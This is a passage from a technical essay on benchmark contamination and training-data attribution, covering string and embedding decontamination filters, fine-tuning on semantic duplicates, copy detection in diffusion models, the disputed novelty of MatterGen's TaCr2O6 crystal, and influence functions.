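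Most decontamination filters look for long strings that a training text shares with a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Full Olmo 3 procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
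| Full Claude Opus 4.5 procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The best single filter has r = 0.065 in the formula for updating on an empty search. Even if it never raised a false alarm, finding no match would multiply the odds that a given training text is not a duplicate by 1/0.935, or about 1.07. A probability of 50% would rise to 52%, or to 53% with all the methods together.

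These recall figures apply to pairs, but people usually want to know about test items, which can have several duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found a few duplicates per CodeForces problem on average. Suppose a problem has three, and the filter catches each independently with probability 6.5%. It then flags at least one of them 18% of the time, so it is somewhat better at detecting that a problem has duplicates than the pairwise figure suggests. If it flags none, a 50% belief that the problem has no duplicates rises to 55%. But the filter is much worse than the pairwise figure suggests at removing all the duplicates from the training data, because it would catch all three only about 3 times in 10,000.

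The measured recall may be too low, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and may have removed the duplicates that string matching catches most easily. It could also be too high, because the test covered only duplicates that an embedding search could find, and the ones it missed may be even harder for a string filter to catch.

Exact copies sometimes get through as well. The search showed that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained word-for-word duplicates of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

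Recent model reports handle matches in meaning differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, describes a filter that looks for shared runs of eight tokens, and says this filter will miss paraphrased or translated test items. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a two-step check of the post-training data against 30 benchmarks. String and embedding similarity produce a shortlist of pairs, and a language model then judges each pair. The language model flagged about 3% of the shortlisted pairs as severe contamination, and the developers removed the training samples involved.

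Embeddings alone would not make a good filter. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search, 60% to 85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and almost none of the pairs below 0.35 were. Any cutoff between those values would let through some duplicates and delete some unrelated texts.

Removing duplicates does not always change benchmark scores much. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, describes an embedding search of the fine-tuning data, followed by a language-model judge and human inspection. Scores on most benchmarks differed little before and after decontamination. But the developers did not count independently constructed related examples as contamination, and many of Spiesberger and colleagues' duplicates are probably of that kind.

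### Training on duplicates

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. The benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic, and the murder mysteries in MuSR, which are long stories from which the model must work out which of two suspects is guilty. A program generates each story from a tree of facts, so the researchers could make semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree or by changing branches that don't affect the answer. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the closest texts in the training data that were not duplicates.

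The table gives accuracy in percent. Where there are two figures, the first is for the half whose duplicates the model trained on ("seen") and the second for the other half ("unseen"). Ranges cover different ways of making or choosing the training items.

| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Close non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 65.3–68.6 |
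| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 22.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, the gain of about 20 points was the same for the seen and unseen halves. Scores stayed flat on a control benchmark of other detective stories and on the control for ZebraLogic. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gains extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

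The fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of the problems in the unseen half, so even a perfect semantic search would have found no matches for them. The model still gained 20 points on those problems from training on others of the same type. It generalized in the sense that it solved problems it had not trained on, but the higher score, even combined with an empty search, does not show that it had become better at reasoning in general.

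How shallow this generalization is remains uncertain because the controls are weak. Without fine-tuning, Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories, where guessing would give about 24%. When a model can barely do a task, it may improve without its score showing it. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. MBPP had the most suitable control, HumanEval, which is also a set of short Python problems. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model's HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself, which looks like ordinary learning of Python.

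The comparison with close non-duplicates is also inconclusive. It is meant to rule out that a similar topic is enough to raise scores, but the texts closest to MuSR problems had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none resembled MuSR problems on inspection. This result shows only that unrelated text does not help, as expected. On MBPP, where close texts exist, scores on unseen problems were 53.6% with semantic duplicates and 48.8% with non-duplicates. The difference may be noise, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

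Besides duplicated problems, the fine-tuning data contained reasoning for each answer, written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning instead, accuracy on MuSR reached about 82% rather than 87%, so part of the gain depends on which model wrote the reasoning.

### How much contamination is realistic?

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. Of the 0.1% of texts closest to a given MBPP problem, 40% were duplicates of it, so they put the rate at 4 in 10,000 for each test item. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and again with 500 of these replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR problems.

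| Model | Unseen problems, clean data | Unseen problems, with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

The gain on unseen problems is 10 to 11 points after ten passes through the data. *soft contamination*, an earlier version of the paper posted on a co-author's website, reported 13 to 19 points. Each story has two suspects, so random guessing would score 50%, and Olmo 3 went from that level to somewhat above it. Part of its gain comes from a decline in the comparison run, which reached 57.4% halfway through training before falling to 51.0%.

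"Natural" is not a good description of this rate. It comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are very common. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, the benchmark with the largest effect, so its natural rate may be zero. CodeForces, which has a few known duplicates per problem, was not part of the fine-tuning experiments. The fine-tuning data also included duplicates of all 125 problems at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of it.

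The MBPP estimate is also hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. The search covered about 350 million texts, so a rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean about 140,000 duplicates of each problem, but an appendix gives a range of tens to a hundred. The smaller figure may count only confirmed pairs, since the judge checked at most a few hundred candidates per problem. Even so, a rate extrapolated from so few candidates is uncertain.

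The effect of duplicates also depends on when they appear in training. Spiesberger and colleagues added them at the last stage, so no later training could dilute them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding by Bordt and colleagues that models can lose the benefit of test items that appeared early in pretraining. The clearest exception was items repeated 144 times. *The Contamination Paradox* explains such differences by a model's capacity to memorize and by how much memorizing the test would reduce its training loss. A duplicate among trillions of pretraining tokens may therefore raise a score only slightly, so the 100% figure for MBPP and the 10-point gain for MuSR can't be combined to estimate how inflated real benchmark scores are.

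Exact copies can also raise scores without even shallow generalization. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to the pretraining corpus of small models. Scores jumped at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, no better than without contamination.

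Whether duplicates lead to recitation or to a transferable skill probably depends on what the model can already do, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the MuSR result. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no competition problems to begin with, so they could score only by memorizing. Olmo 3 has 7 billion parameters, could already solve two thirds of the mysteries, and trained on worked reasoning.

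### Testing the model with altered problems

Researchers can look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour even without access to its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes training on the test items from training on similar ones, and tests for both.

To look for the test items themselves, the researchers gave base models (models before any instruction tuning) a few solved examples and one benchmark question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Across the experiment, it recited 96% of HumanEval, including a misspelling of "example". The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's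 average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

The recomputed score may understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the recited problems anyway. It also doesn't account for semantic duplicates, because only a complete word-for-word match counts. A model trained on a paraphrase of every test question could still be judged uncontaminated.

Testing models on altered problems is a better way to detect training on similar items. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models still solved most of the altered tasks, so most of their skill carried over.

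The drops of 13 and 16 points are consistent with shallow generalization, but they could also mean the altered tasks are harder. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording can raise or lower scores, which memorized test items alone can't explain, and concluded that some apparent contamination is sensitivity to phrasing. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the drop for a model known not to have trained on anything like the original tasks.

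## Nearest neighbours among images and crystals

A search for the source of a generated image has to rely on distance, because an image has no words to look up. The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values in two images.

### Why pixel distance misses copies

Suppose a training image is a row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Shifting the stripes one pixel sideways gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The pattern is still the same, but every pixel differs by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √4 = 2. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 differs from the original by only 0.5 per pixel, so its distance is 1, which makes it a closer match by this measure than the shifted copy.

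Nearest-neighbour checks can also miss copied photographs. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, cut a window of 28 by 28 pixels from the corner of each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They then moved the window diagonally, one pixel at a time, and looked up the nearest neighbour of the shifted version. In one example, a shift of two pixels made a different photograph the nearest neighbour. A model that merely stores shifted training images would therefore pass the check. Theis and colleagues add that such mismatches become more likely in a larger dataset, presumably because it contains more unrelated images that may be closer to the shifted version than the original is. The recall of a pixel search would then fall as the training set grows.

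Copy-detection embeddings address this problem. They come from a neural network trained to give an image and its altered copies similar embeddings. Marion and Wu use one such network, SSCD, and count a generated image as memorized if its cosine similarity to any training image exceeds 0.6. They take this score partly from Somepalli and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that diffusion models, a widely used type of image generator, sometimes reproduce training images.

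The threshold is a convention. An image that scores 0.55 counts as novel, however much of it derives from its nearest neighbour. A small batch of samples can also miss rare copying. If a model copies in one output out of 1,000, even a perfect detector will find no copies in a page of 64 samples 94% of the time.

A model can overfit without copying its training images. Theis and colleagues describe a model that can generate only a small fraction of all plausible images. Each sample may look fine and match nothing in the training set. People can look at only a few samples compared with the vast number of possible images, so they would not notice how much is missing.

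### Comparing with images the model never saw

As with text, a distance needs a held-out baseline. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a statistical test around one. It uses three sets of images: the training set, a held-out set from the same source, and a set that the model generated. For every held-out and every generated image, the test measures the distance to the nearest training image. It then estimates

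Δ = the probability that a random generated image is farther from the training set than a random held-out image

If the model has learned the true distribution, Δ is 1/2. If Δ is well below 1/2, the generated images are closer to the training set than fresh real images are, which Meehan and colleagues call data-copying.

To take an invented case, let three held-out images have distances of 4, 6 and 7, and three generated images distances of 2, 3 and 5. Of the nine possible pairs, only one has the generated image farther away (5 against 4), so the estimate of Δ is 1/9. To check that such a result is not chance, the test converts the number of these pairs, U, into a score:

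Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

Here m and n are the numbers of generated and held-out images. With three of each, Z is −1.5, which could easily be due to chance, and the formula is reliable only with more than 20 of each. With 100 of each and the same share of pairs, Z would be about −9.5, far beyond what chance would produce.

The average over all images can hide copying. Suppose half of a model's images are near-copies, closer to the training set than any held-out image, and the other half are poor images, farther away than any held-out image. Then Δ is exactly 1/2. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into clusters and run the test within each one. On handwritten digits, they found a model with a Z of −8.54 in one cluster and +3.30 in another, so it was copying some kinds of digits and failing to learn others.

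Some researchers measure how far each generated image is from the nearest training image and from the nearest held-out image, and suspect copying if the training image is closer. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) points out that with the usual split of 80% training and 20% held-out data, the nearest training item will tend to be closer even if the model generalizes well, because there are more training items. The similar test of Meehan and colleagues avoids this bias because it measures all distances to the same training set.

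Their test describes groups of images, and van den Burg and Williams object that it can't show how strongly a model memorized a particular image, which their own leave-one-out score measures. When they computed that score for a model trained on CIFAR-10, some of the most strongly memorized photographs looked odd, but others looked no different from those with low scores, so people can't reliably pick out the memorized images by eye.

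### Images made of training patches

A model can also depend on its training images without producing anything close to one of them. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derive and test a mathematical theory of diffusion models that shows how this can happen.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, the best possible guess at the clean image is a weighted average of all the training images. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight of training image yᵢ, given a noisy image x and a noise level σ, is

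wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 2 and 4 from the noisy image. The closer one gets 73% of the weight when σ² is 1, and more than 99.99% when σ² has fallen to 0.1. As the noise disappears, the average approaches a single training image, and the model outputs a copy of it. A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could therefore only copy, so anything original in a diffusion model's output comes from falling short of that objective.

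Kamb and Ganguli trace the shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks. Such a network changes each pixel based only on nearby pixels, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the image. Under these limits, the best guess comes from comparing the patch around each pixel with patches from any position in the training images. Each part of the picture then comes to match its own training patch, and distant parts can match patches from different images. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

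The theory's simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The theory allows any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. This permits stripes two pixels wide, where six of the nine pixels in every patch share the central pixel's colour, but rules out stripes one pixel wide, where only three do. A picture with two-pixel stripes differs from each training image in half its pixels, so a search of whole images would find nothing close, even though every pixel in the picture comes from a training patch.

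They then gave the theory and several trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The datasets were CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of celebrities' faces. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 if the theory predicts the network's output perfectly. The median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each dataset, and around 0.9 for the others. The theory even predicted errors such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of denoising the patches are only a few pixels wide, so one part of the picture forms without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

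Kamb and Ganguli set the theory's patch size at each stage by measuring it in the networks, so the theory was not entirely independent of them. It also fits less well when a network has attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77. A theory in which the model only copies whole training images scored 0.48 on the same outputs, so part of that fit can be achieved without combining patches from different images. In many cases the network with attention seemed to form a coherent object out of the mosaic. Large image generators also use attention, so we can't assume that their outputs are patch mosaics to the same degree.

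Choosing a patch size is like choosing n for n-grams. An image can match no training image even though all its patches occur in the training set, and a search for whole images would not detect the matching patches. Whether such a mosaic counts as generalization is partly a matter of definition, since the model combines the patches in ways that the training set does not contain. But the lack of a near-duplicate does not show that the image is independent of particular training images.

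### Training two models on different images

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, directly tested whether the images a diffusion model generates are independent of the particular photographs it was trained on. They removed duplicates from a dataset of celebrity photographs and drew two subsets with no photograph in common. They trained one model on each subset, gave both models the same starting noise and compared the resulting images.

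With up to 100 photographs per subset, each model reproduced its own training images, so the two models' outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training photographs with some distortion. With about 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the closest photographs in either subset. At that subset size, the models also removed noise from new photographs as accurately as from training photographs.

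Similar faces from models trained on separate subsets of photographs are stronger evidence of generalization than a failed search for near-duplicates. If a face depended on a few particular photographs in one subset, a model that had never seen them should not produce it too. In this respect, the experiment is like deleting passages from a text corpus and retraining. It is also less vulnerable to a similarity measure that misses resemblances. In an ordinary search, such a measure makes the model look more original than it is. Here it would weaken the case for generalization, because the conclusion depends on finding a resemblance between two outputs.

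Agreement alone does not show that the models learned the right thing, since two networks that always produced the same grey square would agree perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this. They define generalization here as independence from the particular training set and treat image quality as a separate matter. Both subsets also came from the same collection of faces, so the result does not show whether the same would hold for other kinds of images.

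The finding is compatible with the outputs being mosaics of patches from training images. A collection of 100,000 faces probably contains almost every common small patch of a face, so two mosaics from separate collections could look nearly the same. Separate collections of 100 photographs would supply different patches. So whether an output depends on particular training images may have less to do with how it is assembled than with how many other images could have supplied the same parts.

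Larger models can still be biased towards their training data without copying any of it. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) found that diffusion models reconstructed noisy versions of training images better than noisy versions of unseen ones, and that the gap widened with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. As training went on, the models' intermediate guesses while generating new images also became more similar to training images relative to unseen images, although their similarity to the unseen images did not fall. A search for copies among the finished images is not designed to find this kind of bias.

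### Measuring novelty and fidelity separately

A model that copies its training images has high fidelity and no novelty, the opposite extreme from Marion and Wu's example of pure noise. Generalization requires both, so a useful evaluation has to distinguish between them.

The usual measures do not reveal copying. The best known, FID, compares the embeddings of a group of generated images with those of a group of real images, and is lower when the two groups are more alike. In one run, Marion and Wu trained a model on 2,048 photographs from CIFAR-10 until it began to copy them. They tracked FID and a similar measure, the sliced Wasserstein distance, against both the training photographs and a separate test set. The distances to the two sets stayed almost equal throughout, although one might expect a model that copies to move closer to the training set and away from the test set.

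The training and test photographs come from the same source, so as groups they are close together. If the distance between the two groups is 1 and the generated images are 10 from the training set, they must be between 9 and 11 from the test set. Copying individual photographs can hardly change that. The copy-detection score does respond to copying, but it doesn't measure quality, so both kinds of measure are necessary. The test loss, which is the model's error on unseen images, can also reveal memorization, but it is a poor guide to how good the images look.

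Some measures of fidelity also use nearest neighbours. They accept a generated image if it falls inside a ball around any real image, where each ball reaches as far as that real image's k-th nearest neighbour. In sparse regions the balls are large. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) reports that visibly distorted versions of real photographs can lie well away from realistic images and still fall inside a ball. A poor image can therefore be far enough from every training image to count as novel and close enough to count as realistic.

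Novelty is also easy to achieve if a small change does little harm. Researchers have trained generative models on checkpoints, which are saved copies of a neural network's weights, to produce weights for new networks, and earlier work claimed that the results were novel. *Generative Modeling of Weights* examines four such methods and finds that they produced either replicas of training checkpoints or, at best, simple interpolations between them. An interpolation is a kind of average. For example, the midpoint of (2, 8) and (6, 4) is (4, 6), which a search for exact copies would report as new because it equals neither.

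The decisive comparison was between the generative methods and two trivial baselines, adding random noise to a checkpoint and averaging several checkpoints. Both baselines also yield working networks whose weights match no training checkpoint, and the generative methods did no better at producing weights that were both different and effective. Unlike a held-out baseline, these trivial baselines show how much novelty and quality a method can achieve without learning anything. The comparison is easy to run when quality is easy to measure, as it is for image classifiers.

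### A crystal that passed the novelty check

A crystal is a small block of atoms, called the unit cell, that repeats in every direction. Two descriptions of the same crystal can look quite different, so the choice of similarity measure matters as much as it does for images. MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft, generates crystals by starting from random elements and positions and removing the randomness step by step. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) trained it on 607,683 structures. They counted a generated crystal as new if it matched nothing in a larger reference set, and 61% met this criterion.

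That check had to account for disorder. In an ordered crystal, each position in the unit cell always holds the same element. In a disordered one, two elements share a position at random, so the same position might hold tantalum in some cells and chromium in others. Databases of calculated structures mostly contain ordered crystals, because the usual quantum-mechanical calculations require a definite atom at each position. A disordered material may therefore appear there as several ordered structures that do not look alike.

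Zeni and colleagues knew about this difficulty. According to the *Peer Review File* (2025) for their paper, a referee wrote that their first definition of novelty was "certainly not enough". They responded with a new matching algorithm that checks whether two structures could be ordered versions of the same disordered material. They also added about 117,700 disordered structures to the reference set from the ICSD, a database of experimentally reported crystals, and the referee was satisfied.

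A near-copy of a known crystal can pass a novelty check if its atoms are slightly displaced, much as a near-copy of an image can if its pixels are shifted. An appendix to *MatterGen* (2023), the preprint, gives the example of NaNiIO₆, which the novelty filter of that time had passed as new even though it was in the training set. According to the appendix, a generated crystal may not match a known one until a calculation has moved its atoms to their lowest-energy positions. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) describes an unmatched crystal that appears to be a training structure with a single nickel atom removed, and another that appears to be two training structures stacked together.

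To test MatterGen in the laboratory, Zeni and colleagues set four target values for the bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression. They generated 8,192 candidates for each value, filtered them for novelty and stability, and chose four to synthesize. They succeeded with one, TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen had designed for a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa). The best estimate from measurements was 169 GPa. The sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium mixed over the same positions. Microsoft's announcement of MatterGen calls the material novel and mentions the disorder as a caveat.

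Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified the sample as a known compound, a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. Chemists first described it in 1971, and others published its structure in 1972. Both the ICSD and MatterGen's reference set list it. The training data also contains at least three ordered stand-ins for it under the formula TaCrO₄. The search therefore covered the right data, but the matching step failed to match the sample to the known compound.

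Three differences make the connection hard to see, and one is disorder. In the crystal MatterGen proposed, each metal position is set as either tantalum or chromium, whereas in the known compound the two metals are mixed at random across all the metal positions.

MatterGen's crystal therefore has a unit cell three times as tall as that of the known compound, although the underlying arrangement of positions is the same. The basic cell of this structure type, called rutile, has two metal atoms and four oxygen atoms. Two metal positions can't hold tantalum and chromium in a ratio of one to two, so the ordered version needs three basic cells stacked in a column, with two tantalum and four chromium atoms. When the metals mix at random, the three cells are the same on average, so one basic cell is enough to describe the crystal.

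The third difference is orientation. In drawings of the synthesised and the known structure, the groups of oxygen atoms around each metal atom point in different directions. Rotating one drawing by 90 degrees about the vertical axis makes them coincide, so orientation does not distinguish the two structures. After the rotation, the oxygen positions differ by 0.008 of the cell's width, which is less than the measurement uncertainty. The cells differ by less than 0.1% in width and 0.6% in height.

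Juelsholt also reanalysed the X-ray data from the sample. Zeni and colleagues had fixed the thermal motion of the atoms at zero, which is physically impossible and affects the estimated proportions. With realistic motion, Juelsholt found that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, compared with 33% in MatterGen's design and 50% in the known compound. By this estimate the sample was nearer to the known compound than to the design. That result is sensitive to the settings, because a deliberately less realistic one gave 41%, slightly nearer to the design. Juelsholt concedes that the composition may still be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again.

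In MatterGen's favour, nobody had reported a compound with exactly one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms. Juelsholt acknowledges this and says that scientists disagree about whether such a compound counts as new. He thinks it does not, because tantalum and chromium oxides form a solid solution, in which the proportions can vary continuously over a wide range while the structure stays the same. One can therefore predict endless new compositions. He would accept one as a discovery if nobody had explored that region of the series or if the composition had unusually good properties. But the known compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than the 169 GPa measured for the sample.

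Juelsholt also faults MatterGen for failing to predict the known compound, which is harder to compress. This argument is weaker, because Zeni and colleagues filtered their candidates for novelty, and a working filter would have removed the known compound even if the model had proposed it.

The proportions may also explain why the compound passed the check. The matching algorithm tests whether two structures are versions of the same disordered material, and a crystal with a ratio of one to two is not an ordered version of one with equal amounts. Juelsholt, however, attributes the missed match to disorder and the many possible choices of unit cell. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge that structures they count as distinct could be alloys that differ only in their proportions. If the proportions explain the result, the algorithm worked as they had defined it, and the dispute is about how similar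 two structures must be to count as near-duplicates. A looser rule would have caught this compound, but it would also reject new compositions whose exact proportions give them useful properties.

Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so his paper does not include their side. Later papers have adopted his reading to different degrees. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reports it as an argument that the sample belongs to a known family of solid solutions. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) goes further than Juelsholt and states that a disordered form of TaCr₂O₆ itself was made in 1971. It also notes that a compound missing from the ICSD may still have been reported in the literature, so even a perfect matching algorithm would miss some known materials.

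The reference set can be even narrower. *Inverse Materials Design via Joint Generation of Crystal Structures* (2026) tests a newer model with MatterGen's algorithm and the public reference set of 845,997 structures, which come from two databases of calculated materials. A compound listed only in the ICSD would count as new.

One wrongly classified crystal does not show that MatterGen only reproduces its training data. Juelsholt found no known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions except TaCr₂O₆ and some iron-based oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already described as probably disordered. This is again a search that failed to find matches, though an expert carried it out. The crystals that MatterGen rediscovered are better evidence. Zeni and colleagues report that it generated more than 2,000 experimentally confirmed structures that were not in its training set. These are successes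 that they could check, much like two separately trained models producing the same face. But they relied on the same matching algorithm to establish that the training set lacked these crystals, and some of the crystals may have had close relatives there, as TaCr₂O₆ did.

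## Influence functions: which training examples changed the output

The searches so far look for training items that resemble an output, but an item can resemble an output without having changed it, as in the ten times table example. Data attribution tries to estimate how much each training item contributed to a model's behaviour.

The usual definition of a contribution is the leave-one-out effect. Remove one training item, train the model again on everything else, and compare the two models on the output in question, which researchers call the query. The comparison normally uses the loss, which for text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the query:

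leave-one-out effect of an item = loss on the query without the item − loss on the query with it

A positive effect means the item made the output more likely. If the effect is 0.69, the output is half as likely without the item. The score that van den Burg and Williams use for memorization is the special case in which the query is the removed item.

Measuring every training example's effect on the output would require retraining the model once per example, which is infeasible for a language model. An influence function approximates the effect without retraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s and its use on neural networks to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang.

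### The influence formula

For a model with n training items, the approximation is

effect of removing item z ≈ (1/n) · g(query)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

It has three parts besides the factor 1/n, which is each item's share of the average loss:

- g(z), the training gradient, is the slope of the loss on z with respect to each of the model's parameters. Training on z pushes the parameters down this slope, and removing z lets them drift back up.
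- H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training loss. Its inverse turns a push into a movement. Where the loss curves sharply, the other training items hold the parameters in place, so removing z hardly moves them. Where it is nearly flat, they move further.
- g(query), the query gradient, turns that movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the query.

The formula can be checked by hand on a model that estimates a mean. Suppose the training items are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each item x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, which is 4. The gradient for the item 10 is then 4 − 10 = −6. The curvature is 1 and there are four items, so the formula predicts that removing 10 shifts θ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of the remaining items is 2, so the true shift is −2.

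The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature of all four items. Removing the 10 leaves only three quarters of that curvature, and −1.5 divided by 3/4 is −2. With a million items, this error would be about one part in a million. The error grows if we remove many items at once. Removing both the 3 and the 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, but the formula predicts a fall of only 1.25.

Now let the query be the number 5, whose gradient is 4 − 5 = −1.

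| Item removed | Distance from the query | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | +1.50 | +4.00 |

A nearest-neighbour search would pick 3, the training item closest to the query, but removing 3 would improve the model's fit to the query because the mean would move towards 5. The only item that supports the query is 10, which is the furthest from it. The formula badly underestimates the effect of 10, partly because it treats the query's loss as a straight line, but it ranks the four items correctly, which is often all that researchers want from influence scores.

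### Scaling it to language models

Even a model with 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries. That matrix is too large to store, let alone invert, so practical methods use a simpler approximation.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and scores a training item by the dot product of its gradient and the query's. This takes less compute but can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1. The query's gradient is (1, 1), item A's is (10, 0) and item B's is (0, 1). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature gives A 0.1 and B 1, so B ranks higher.

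TrackStar first compresses the gradients with random matrices, which roughly preserve how closely any two gradients are aligned. It then estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary and gives less weight to directions that dominate the queries' gradients.

K-FAC estimates the curvature within each layer of the network and ignores the curvature between layers. It also assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, so two small matrices are enough to describe the layer. Some layers in the small version of GPT-2 have 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, and therefore 2.4 million weights. The full curvature matrix for such a layer has 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 10 million in total. EK-FAC refines the estimate with another pass through the data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*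 (2023) was the first work to apply EK-FAC to large language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters.

All these methods need the model's weights to compute gradients and the training corpus for examples to score. Outsiders don't have access to either for a closed commercial model.

### A different question from retraining

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks rarely get there, because developers stop training early and the loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. The Hessian has no inverse when there are flat directions. The standard fix, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. In the example of the mean, a damping constant of 1 would double the curvature and halve the predicted shift to −0.75.

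Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated why influence estimates differ from retraining in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They found three main reasons. The formula describes a small move away from the trained model, while retraining starts from scratch and may end at a different solution. Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were. And if the network had not finished training, the retrained one may differ because it trained for longer. Errors from the straight-line approximation and from inverting the curvature approximately were much smaller.

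Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the formula does approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the result of raising the trained model's loss on one training item while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. To compare the PBRF with retraining, they deleted 20 random training images for each network, one at a time, and recorded the change in test loss. The table shows how well the influence estimates ranked these changes for networks that classify handwritten digits. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

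| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

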